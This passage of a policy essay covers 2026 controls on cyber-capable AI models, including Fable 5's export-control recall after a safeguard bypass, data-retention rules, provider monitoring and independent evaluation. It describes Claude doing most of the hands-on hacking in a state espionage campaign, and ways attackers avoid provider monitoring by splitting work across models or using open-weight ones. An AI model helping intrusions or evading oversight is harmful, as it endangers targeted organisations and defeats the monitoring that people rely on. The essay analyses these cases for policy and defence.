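Foreign organisations depend on the US government as well as the provider for access. The second Glasswing group covered more than 15 countries, which left most governments waiting. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only US organisations could use it, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to add others in the US and abroad. A foreign grid operator that wants to test its own control systems with top-tier tools needs a review in which the US government takes part, and the operator has no say in the decision. The US government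 may have good security reasons for this, since an exploit written to test one country's grid could also be used to attack another's.

Axios described Anthropic and OpenAI as kingmakers. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be the best home for this work in the medium term. Such a body would address part of the complaint, much as Shevlane's neutral third party would have for GPT-3. In December the two companies were still making most of the decisions themselves.

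### Whether the danger was as great as claimed

Anthropic had other reasons to limit Mythos Preview. In the spring of 2026 it was short of computing power, and the price suggests the model was expensive to run. When it released Fable 5 in June, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, and to restore it when it had enough capacity. Restriction was also good publicity for a security product, as was Anthropic's private warning to senior officials that Mythos made large cyberattacks much more likely that year, which Fortune (2026) relayed from an Axios report. OpenAI, too, regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

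These motives don't show that the danger was invented. Developers confirmed and fixed the flaws that Anthropic described in detail, and OpenAI reached a similar view of its own model five months later. It is less clear how far ahead Mythos was. Fortune reported in April that Opus 4.6, on sale since February, could already find unknown flaws (zero-days) in working software. Anthropic claimed that Mythos could find many more of them with less human help and turn them into working exploits.

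Later tests suggest that such skills soon reach lesser models. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 81.3% on a test of rediscovering known flaws and 67.6% on a test of simulated attacks, while Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% and 61.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, at a quarter of Astra's price per token, succeeded in 50.5% of attempts on the test where Astra succeeded in 53.5%. A rule that restricted only the largest model would not have covered Opus 5.5 or Sol. The companies ran these tests themselves, using prepared tasks that are easier than searching millions of lines of code for a flaw nobody has reported.

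There is also evidence that good defences still work. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved. Finding flaws is the skill defenders need most, and Anthropic made this capability available to everyone in September without waiting for other companies to catch up. The case for vetting is stronger for writing exploits, because it has fewer legitimate users.

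### How long the exclusivity lasted

The answer depends on which capability is meant.

| What someone without vetting could use | From | Time after Mythos Preview's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, with most cyber work blocked | 9 June | Two months |
| Claude Fable 5.1, able to look for flaws but not to write exploits | 1 September | Nearly five months |
| An open-weight model from Zhipu, about as good as Mythos Preview at building attack programs | September | Five months |
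| Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra for writing exploits | Not available by early December | Eight months so far |

If the tests cited in the House committees' report are right that Zhipu's model matches Mythos Preview, only vetted defenders had this ability for about five months, less time than Anthropic's June forecast implied. Zhipu is only one company, not the "many" Anthropic predicted, and its model would still be well behind Mythos 5.2. But anyone with the hardware can run it without applying for access.

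## The June 2026 export-control order on Claude Fable 5

Providers were already limiting which countries could use their models before the US government intervened. OpenAI keeps a list of supported countries for its API, and China has never been on it, though many Chinese developers used the API anyway. In June 2024 OpenAI told them that it would start blocking traffic from unsupported places on 9 July. It gave little explanation beyond enforcing its existing policy. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu quickly offered these developers free tokens and help with switching, so the block sent customers to OpenAI's Chinese rivals. Microsoft continued to sell OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese customers through Azure, so the block hurt small developers without such contracts most.

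In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries where it does not offer Claude, such as China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore lost access even though Anthropic sells Claude there. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to serve China's military or to train competing models through distillation. According to Anthropic's 2026 allegations, companies could still get access through resellers, so the rule restricted subsidiaries that followed it more than those willing to evade it.

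A provider can at least roughly check a customer's location and ownership from internet addresses and business records. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to sort its users by nationality, which Anthropic had no way of doing.

### Three days on sale

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for models with strong hacking abilities. Developers could let the government try such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to outside partners, and officials would help choose those partners. This part of the order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two new models under a different law.

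Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer cyber filters, to vetted customers only. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable beforehand and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted officials, and that the Treasury Secretary and the national cyber director then called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks,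 formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) quotes an unnamed senior official who blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the loss of trust. Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, which had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws.

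At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to get a licence before supplying either model to any other country, or to a foreign national anywhere. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reported that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but gave no details of the weakness that had prompted the letter.

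Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and objected that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company later explained that it could not reliably check nationality in real time. A payment card or internet address suggests where someone lives but not which passport they hold, and a developer's single API key carries requests from all its staff and customers. With penalties threatened and no time to check identities, Anthropic had no safe way to keep even part of the service running. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) suggested that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose, since it made the order hurt American customers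 too.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials the next day, but the meeting ended without a deal, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. He did not lift the ban on Fable. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of approved organisations at more than 100, all in the US. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

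To restore access to Fable, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services the next day and to Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms soon afterwards.

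| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The general public | Project Glasswing's members |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The general public | Approved US organisations, with others to follow |

Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, quoted in Baran (2026), *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, is dated 30 June. Some reports put Fable's return in mid-June, which can't be right. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 API Is Back*, for example, gives 19 June.

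Even after the licence requirement ended, Anthropic restored Mythos only to US organisations and said it was working with the government on access for other organisations.

### Whether answering a question is an export

American export rules cover information, such as the plans for a controlled machine, as well as goods. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner there, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, letting a German engineer study the plans in an Ohio office counts as an export to Germany. Citizens and permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreigners for this purpose.

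Commerce normally needs time to write a new rule and collect public comments. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, with which the department can privately impose a licence requirement on one company, effective immediately. Commerce had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation meant to keep goods and technology from the military intelligence services of certain countries.

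The second ground fits the order poorly because it concerns particular users in particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner in the world, including a Canadian programmer in Toronto and a British hospital.

A harder question is what Anthropic had supposedly exported. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three possibilities:

- **The weights.** They clearly count as technology, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. A control on the weights would affect only foreign employees who can get at them, possibly including people needed to fix the safeguards.
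- **The answers.** If Claude told a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer itself might be technology, and the user would certainly have received it. This would cover only dangerous answers, so it justifies a ban on all foreign use only if the filters can't stop them.
- **Access to the running model.** Here every request from a foreigner would need a licence, whatever it was about. Lutnick's letter seems to depend on this reading, which is the hardest to defend.

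Commerce had long taken the opposite view. Its export bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's server is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote use. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

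Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's possible reply that access might amount to handing over some of the technology, because it makes distillation possible. The essay answers that the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Claude customers get less than that, because they receive only the program's output.

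The reply is also too broad. If the chance of distillation made access to a model an export, access to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and every other strong hosted model would be an export too, yet Commerce restricted none of them.

The government's most promising theory seems to be that the model's answers are exports, but that theory supports a different remedy. A rule against exporting dangerous answers would require the provider to filter them, at least for foreigners, without restricting anyone else's access. Anthropic and the government settled on something close to this, and Fable returned with a stricter filter and no nationality check.

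The Next Web (2026) reported that a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to cancel the order. The American company makes software for lawyers and has employees in Canada. Lutnick lifted the order a week later, so the court probably had little reason to decide whether he had the authority to issue it.

### What customers lost and what rivals could gain

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Anthropic withdrew it, so few builders can have depended on it heavily. The most exposed had set their software to switch automatically to the newest Claude model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that such connections could fail even at companies whose staff were all American. The law firm advised clients to search their sales systems, coding tools and automated agents for hidden uses of the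 two models, find out which foreign staff could reach them, and check contracts and data rules before moving the work to a different model.

Anthropic's other models stayed available, and Claude Opus 4.8 was the obvious substitute because it already answered the requests that Fable's filters blocked. Builders who switched to it remained Anthropic's customers. OpenAI could offer GPT-5.5, but its next model was not yet public. Competitors therefore probably gained little revenue directly. Any larger gain would have come from builders who arranged a backup provider, or from foreign customers who concluded that an American model could suddenly become unavailable.

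The vetted organisations using Mythos had fewer options because no equally capable model was available to them. For two weeks, defenders of important systems went without the tool Anthropic had given them to find flaws before attackers did. Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm. That is hard to believe when the product had existed for less than a week, but a small firm can be badly hurt if it has promised customers something built on the newest model.

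The version that returned was also less useful to ordinary customers. The new filter blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic passed those to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also found that Fable refused basic biology questions. Subscribers could spend only half their weekly allowance on Fable and would soon have to pay extra for any use. Anthropic had always planned to include Fable in subscriptions only briefly, so the cap doesn't show that the order raised the company's costs. Anthropic later extended subscribers' access to 12 July.

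Foreign organisations waited longest for Mythos. Semafor reported that American officials worried that one of Anthropic's partners, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China. Officials in Europe and other allied countries complained about depending on decisions made in Washington. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called the order a "kill switch" and said it showed that the European Union needed its own AI. Their argument is a good one for hosted American models. It also helps explain why a European company might accept a weaker open-weight model, even a Chinese one, that no government can turn off.

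### The government's part in releasing GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick allowed some customers to regain access to Mythos, OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6. Press reports attributed the delay in the full release to the government, and OpenAI confirmed this. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown officials the models and its plans before the launch and had limited access at their request.

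The preview included about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The government approved each customer individually, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) attributed the request to the national cyber director's office and the White House's science and technology office. Officials reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to look for threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the models. The eligibility criteria were not public.

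OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and people who defend computer systems. The company expected to release the models to everyone within weeks, and did so in July.

A delay before release does less damage than a recall, because nobody has yet built anything on the model. The government also only asked OpenAI, whereas it ordered Anthropic, but OpenAI had just watched the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's best models and had strong reason to agree. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the route in the June executive order. Given that warning, the scheme is voluntary only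 in a narrow legal sense.

### Recall and the complaint about process

The strongest defence of the order is the ordinary logic of export control, which Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes as stopping the risky transfer first and settling the technical argument afterwards. If the weakness had let foreign hackers use Mythos's full abilities, each day of discussion could have done lasting harm, while a mistaken shutdown could be undone. Anthropic stopped all use of Fable within hours, fixed the filter on its own servers, and restored the model in just under three weeks. No customer kept an unfiltered copy in the meantime.

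It is much less clear whether the weakness was serious enough to justify the order. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from China's Moonshot, could all identify the flaws in Amazon's report. It also found that even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the one attack demonstration Fable had produced. Sacks, by contrast, described the weakness as enough to make a working cyber weapon. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the weakness, but it made specific claims that others could check, and the government published no evidence to support Sacks.

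Kessler told the committee that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon. He named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers thought highly of both Fable's original safeguards and the new ones. If true, this casts some doubt on Kessler's account, though CAISI may still have considered the reported weakness worth fixing.

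Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Amodei had called for such a power days before the letter arrived, provided that outside testers had found unacceptable risks and there were protections against arbitrary decisions. The company complained that the order came with no published standard, written evidence or independent review. Kessler confirmed that Commerce had not put the order through the interagency review that export licences normally get, and said it didn't have to.

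The history between Anthropic and the government makes the lack of safeguards worse. Earlier in the year, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company in response. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. None of this shows that Lutnick acted out of spite, and the Amazon report gave him a real reason to act. But without a published test for when a weakness justifies a recall, outsiders couldn't tell whether the order was a security decision or a punishment. The government also reportedly had no plan to restrict other models with similar abilities.

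The settlement also covered much more than the flaw. To have the order lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, tell the government about malicious use, and work with it on protocols for releasing future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Some of the commitments are sensible for a company in Anthropic's position, and several extend work it was already doing with the government. But Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse any of them while its best product was switched off.

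Congress could make such orders both fast and fair by letting officials suspend a hosted model for a few days on limited evidence, but requiring them to give reasons and persuade an independent reviewer before keeping it offline longer. Anthropic proposed part of what such a reviewer would need, a common scale for weaknesses in safeguards. It would score how much a technique adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's own description, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two.

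Nobody could have recalled Fable if Anthropic had published its weights. Reddie notes that export rules have in practice not restricted open-weight models, since they cannot be contained after publication. Kimi K2.7 remained free to download throughout the weeks Fable was offline.

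## What a provider can see: the espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it never gave customers a copy. Stopping a single harmful customer is harder, because the provider first has to notice what that customer is doing. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. It labelled the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state was behind it.

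According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, such as searching networks for weaknesses and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while its human supervisor spent two to ten minutes.

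Anthropic's evidence came from the requests and answers that passed through its service. At the busiest times the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is too fast for a person at a keyboard. It also sent Claude far more data than Claude wrote back, a sign that Claude was analysing stolen files. Anthropic could also see that Claude reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the group had to check its results.

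The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign. Anthropic hasn't disclosed exactly what alerted it or when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it ran unnoticed. The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations when it thought this appropriate, and shared information with the authorities and industry partners. It then improved its filters for cyberattacks and began building systems to catch such campaigns earlier. It published its account in November.

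### What outsiders could not check

Anthropic didn't name the victims or explain how it had traced the group to China. SC Media noted that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the link. Anthropic also left out indicators of compromise, technical traces such as internet addresses and file signatures that other organisations can use to look for the same intruder. CyberScoop reported that security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that defenders could do nothing with the report. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, replied that the company had shared the indicators privately with organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it. Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical information, according to an article archived by the AI Incident Database.

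Other researchers doubted the claim about Claude's share of the work, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Even if the figure is accurate, it is hard to interpret, because a few minutes spent choosing a target may matter more than hours of scanning. SC Media put the success rate at 10 to 17%, which could mean that the victims had good defences or that the method didn't work very well.

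Anthropic had good reasons to keep victims' names and its detection methods private. Because it sells AI to defenders, it also had an interest in showing that AI has changed hacking, though it had little to gain from inventing a story in which its own product helped spies. Sharing details privately helps the defenders who receive them but leaves everyone else unable to test Anthropic's account.

A case that Anthropic published in September 2026 is easier to check. Anthropic listed the malware that a Russian-speaking group used and included indicators of compromise. Its attribution agreed with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking unit that Western governments tie to Russian intelligence. Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July, so a second company had evidence of part of the same operation.

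### Filters, patterns and people

Monitoring starts with single requests, and the simplest filters compare an upload with known material. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material (Anthropic 2026). It found 12,614 cases by matching files against fingerprints of known images, and another 2,018 with a classifier that looks for new ones. Google combines classifiers with protections trained into Gemini, and disables the accounts of people who abuse the model.

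Text is harder to judge because attackers and defenders can ask the same question. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze of OpenAI describes a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Security staff ask both questions at work, so only the combination, or what follows it, might look suspicious.

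Suppose a filter flags 1% of an honest security team's requests and 3% of an attacker's (both figures are invented). A single flag would be weak evidence of an attack. Over 1,000 requests, the honest team would get about 10 flags, usually between 4 and 16, and the attacker about 30. The provider can use that difference only if it keeps some record of earlier requests.

Identity checks can help a provider recognise a banned customer who returns, but not a thief using an honest customer's key. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who stole AI keys from a victim's software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The account holder was genuine, so only a change in how the account was used could have revealed the theft.

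Human reviewers confirm misuse and dismiss mistaken flags, but they can read only a tiny part of the traffic. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals. The error rate for all bans is unknown. It would be about 0.4% if every wrongly banned user had appealed and won, but many probably gave up or opened another account. Investigators study only a small fraction of cases closely. One Anthropic analysis covered 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, and about two-thirds of them had used Claude to build attack tools (Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026)).

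Providers publish part of this work in threat reports. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). A provider can see things that a social network cannot. In a case from OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), people running fake American and Chinese-immigrant personas asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which revealed the precautions they took against discovery. But a provider doesn't see what happens after the text leaves its service, so OpenAI has to look at other platforms to judge whether such campaigns reach anyone. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), it concluded that the popularity of the accounts posting the material mattered more than the use of AI.

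Google is in a better position to connect the two. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on both Gemini and the work of Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for the victims. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use it on a large scale, but Google thought its discovery of the flaw may have prevented that.

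By September 2026, Anthropic had found attackers of every kind it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, using GTG-1002's methods. It had found no cyberattacks using Fable or Mythos. The stronger safeguards on those models may explain this, but Fable had been public for less than three months when the reporting period ended in August.

### Thirty days of logs

Under zero data retention, a provider can screen each request as it arrives but can't later compare its text with the rest of the account's traffic. Anthropic withdrew this option for Mythos and Fable on 9 June 2026, when its 30-day retention rule took effect. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company's staff can't read the stored requests and answers by default. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can read them, and a log they can't alter records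 each access. Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

The rule overrode zero-retention agreements that customers had already negotiated, as the research firm Forrester warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. A customer who wanted to keep those terms had to use an older or weaker Claude model. Microsoft, which sells Fable through its cloud, restricted its employees' use of the model within a day while its lawyers studied the rule, Reuters reported, citing The Verge. Law firms hold privileged documents, banks hold information that could move markets, and drug companies hold patients' safety reports. Many of these organisations must control who sees such material, and letting another company store it means changing contracts and notifying clients.

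In August Anthropic admitted in a risk report that the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow." A week later OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention on its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a new system, Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across a customer's related requests and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem. OpenAI can act on that information, but its staff can't read the text unless the customer chooses to share it, for instance to appeal.

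Anthropic changed its data retention policy at the beginning of September. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributed the change to pushback from businesses. The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, reached public beta on 23 November. Customers still have to keep 30 days of logs for Fable and Mythos, but can store them in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the logs periodically and alerts the customer. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't see the related text, according to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

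| Arrangement | Who holds the requests and answers | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June rule for Fable and Mythos | Anthropic or the cloud company, for 30 days | The full text, if its systems flag it |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, for 30 days | That an alert occurred |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI in a form that only the customer's keys can unlock | The type and severity of the problem |
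| Ordinary zero data retention | Nobody at the provider | The results of checks on single requests |
| Open-weight model on the user's own machines | The user, if anyone | Nothing |

The strongest Claude models therefore still require logs, but Anthropic no longer has to hold them. The June rule still applies to subscribers outside the enterprise plans, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic designed the new system with more than 100 customers, and its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and all the largest American banks (Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). Banks had enough bargaining power to change the policy, unlike individual programmers.

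The rule doesn't follow capability very closely either. Anthropic did not apply it to its latest Opus model, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026). Yet Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, had beaten Mythos 5.1 on two of Anthropic's own hacking tests.

Alerting the customer works well when somebody has stolen its key or an AI agent exceeds its instructions, because the customer's security team knows what normal activity looks like. It works badly when the customer is the attacker. Anthropic offers the system only to eligible organisations, which presumably screens out most such customers, and an alert without text may still be enough to suspend one. But according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), the alerts that customers receive also contain no requests or answers,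 so investigators would have to ask for the logs. Anthropic could not have written its account of GTG-1002 from alerts alone.

Competition gave Anthropic a reason to solve the privacy problem, and the resulting system preserves more monitoring than ordinary zero retention does. OpenAI's announcement can't have been the only cause, since Anthropic was already developing the system in August. But from September until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with no retention, although Anthropic was still saying that effective detection required stored data. Anthropic evidently decided that losing those customers would be worse than a few months of weaker monitoring.

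### Misuse the provider sees only in part

Resale leaves the provider with less evidence of misuse. When customers buy Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the new safeguards and the data never leaves its systems. A responsible company is still in charge in those cases, so less scrupulous intermediaries, like the resellers in the distillation campaigns, are a bigger problem. A criminal service called Xanthorox claimed to be a private AI built for malware and phishing, but it combined commercial and open-source AI tools, according to Security Affairs' *Google*, which also describes a black market in stolen API keys. Google disabled the accounts connected with this abuse.

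Attackers can also divide their work among several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat actors may use different models at different stages of an operation. WPTV's *‘Evolution, not revolution’* reports that many of those OpenAI had caught by October 2025 were also using models such as Claude or DeepSeek. Anthropic's GTG-1002 report acknowledges that it covers only what the group did with Claude. If the attacker in the earlier example spread its 1,000 requests evenly over three providers, each would see about 10 flags, compared with 3 for an honest team. Each provider would have a weaker signal and see only part of the plan. Providers can compensate by sharing what they find, as they have begun to do for distillation.

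Open-weight models send no records to their maker. GTG-1002 relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, and its own contribution was software that connected them to Claude. If it had connected them to an open-weight model on its own machines, there would have been no accounts to ban and no ten-day investigation, and finding the group would have depended on the victims' defences.

Attackers have kept using hosted models long after capable open-weight ones appeared. Every cyber case in Anthropic's September report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Hosted models are convenient and often better, so monitoring them still catches attackers. Monitoring becomes less useful as open-weight models such as Zhipu's catch up.

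Open-weight models also limit how strict a provider can be with honest customers. A hospital that can't accept logging may run one itself, where no provider watches for a stolen password or an agent that gets out of control. The hospital may have excellent privacy reasons, and its patients may be better off. But with each customer who leaves, the provider loses traffic it could have compared with other traffic. A company that monitors more than its rivals also bears the whole cost in lost sales, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

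### Who watches the provider

Almost all the figures above come from the providers themselves. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) built on Shevlane's idea of structured access to examine how much access outside researchers need. They sorted access by what a researcher can do with a model, from reading its answers to changing its weights, and compared these levels with what different kinds of research require. They wanted researchers to have as much access as their work needs without providers handing over the model.

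They recommended a special research API with several features that ordinary customers often lack:

- Clear information about which model is answering, since a provider can change a model without notice and make an experiment impossible to repeat.
- The probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and control over how it chooses among them. These can show that a model almost gave a harmful answer, which a sample of its replies might miss.
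- Fine-tuning, which lets researchers test how easily further training removes a safeguard.
- Families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size, so that researchers can tell what caused a change in behaviour.

Bucknall and Trager also recognised that wider access raises the risk of theft and costs the provider money. Since then, providers have narrowed access. Anthropic has hidden Claude's full reasoning, and OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new customers.

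Providers' terms also discourage testing. They generally forbid customers to bypass safeguards, which testers must try to do. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that researchers who test models in good faith risk losing their accounts or being sued. It proposes that companies promise not to punish researchers who follow rules on responsible disclosure. Some providers run access programmes for researchers, but these let the company choose its own examiners. Better monitoring makes the problem worse, because a researcher who sends hundreds of probing requests looks much like an attacker.

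Some governments now require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and its code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm.

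These laws might not have covered GTG-1002. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic reported no harm of that kind, so it probably would not have had to report the campaign. The state keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries. Governments can demand more information through investigations, such as the American consumer-protection inquiry in the next section, but those usually start after something has gone wrong.

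In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed. That month Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Anthropic had also promised to work with METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, on an independent review of incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Evaluators inside a company could examine unreleased models, staff decisions and internal incidents that API customers don't see.

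The pledges are voluntary, and their value depends on who pays the evaluators, whether the company can dismiss them, and whether they can publish criticism without its permission. Evaluators would also need different access from the kind Bucknall and Trager described. To check the 80 to 90% figure for GTG-1002, they would have to read the group's requests and see how Anthropic counted the work. For customers on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's own staff can't read the logs, so an evaluator working with them couldn't either without the customer's consent.

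## What competition law says about model prices and refusals to supply

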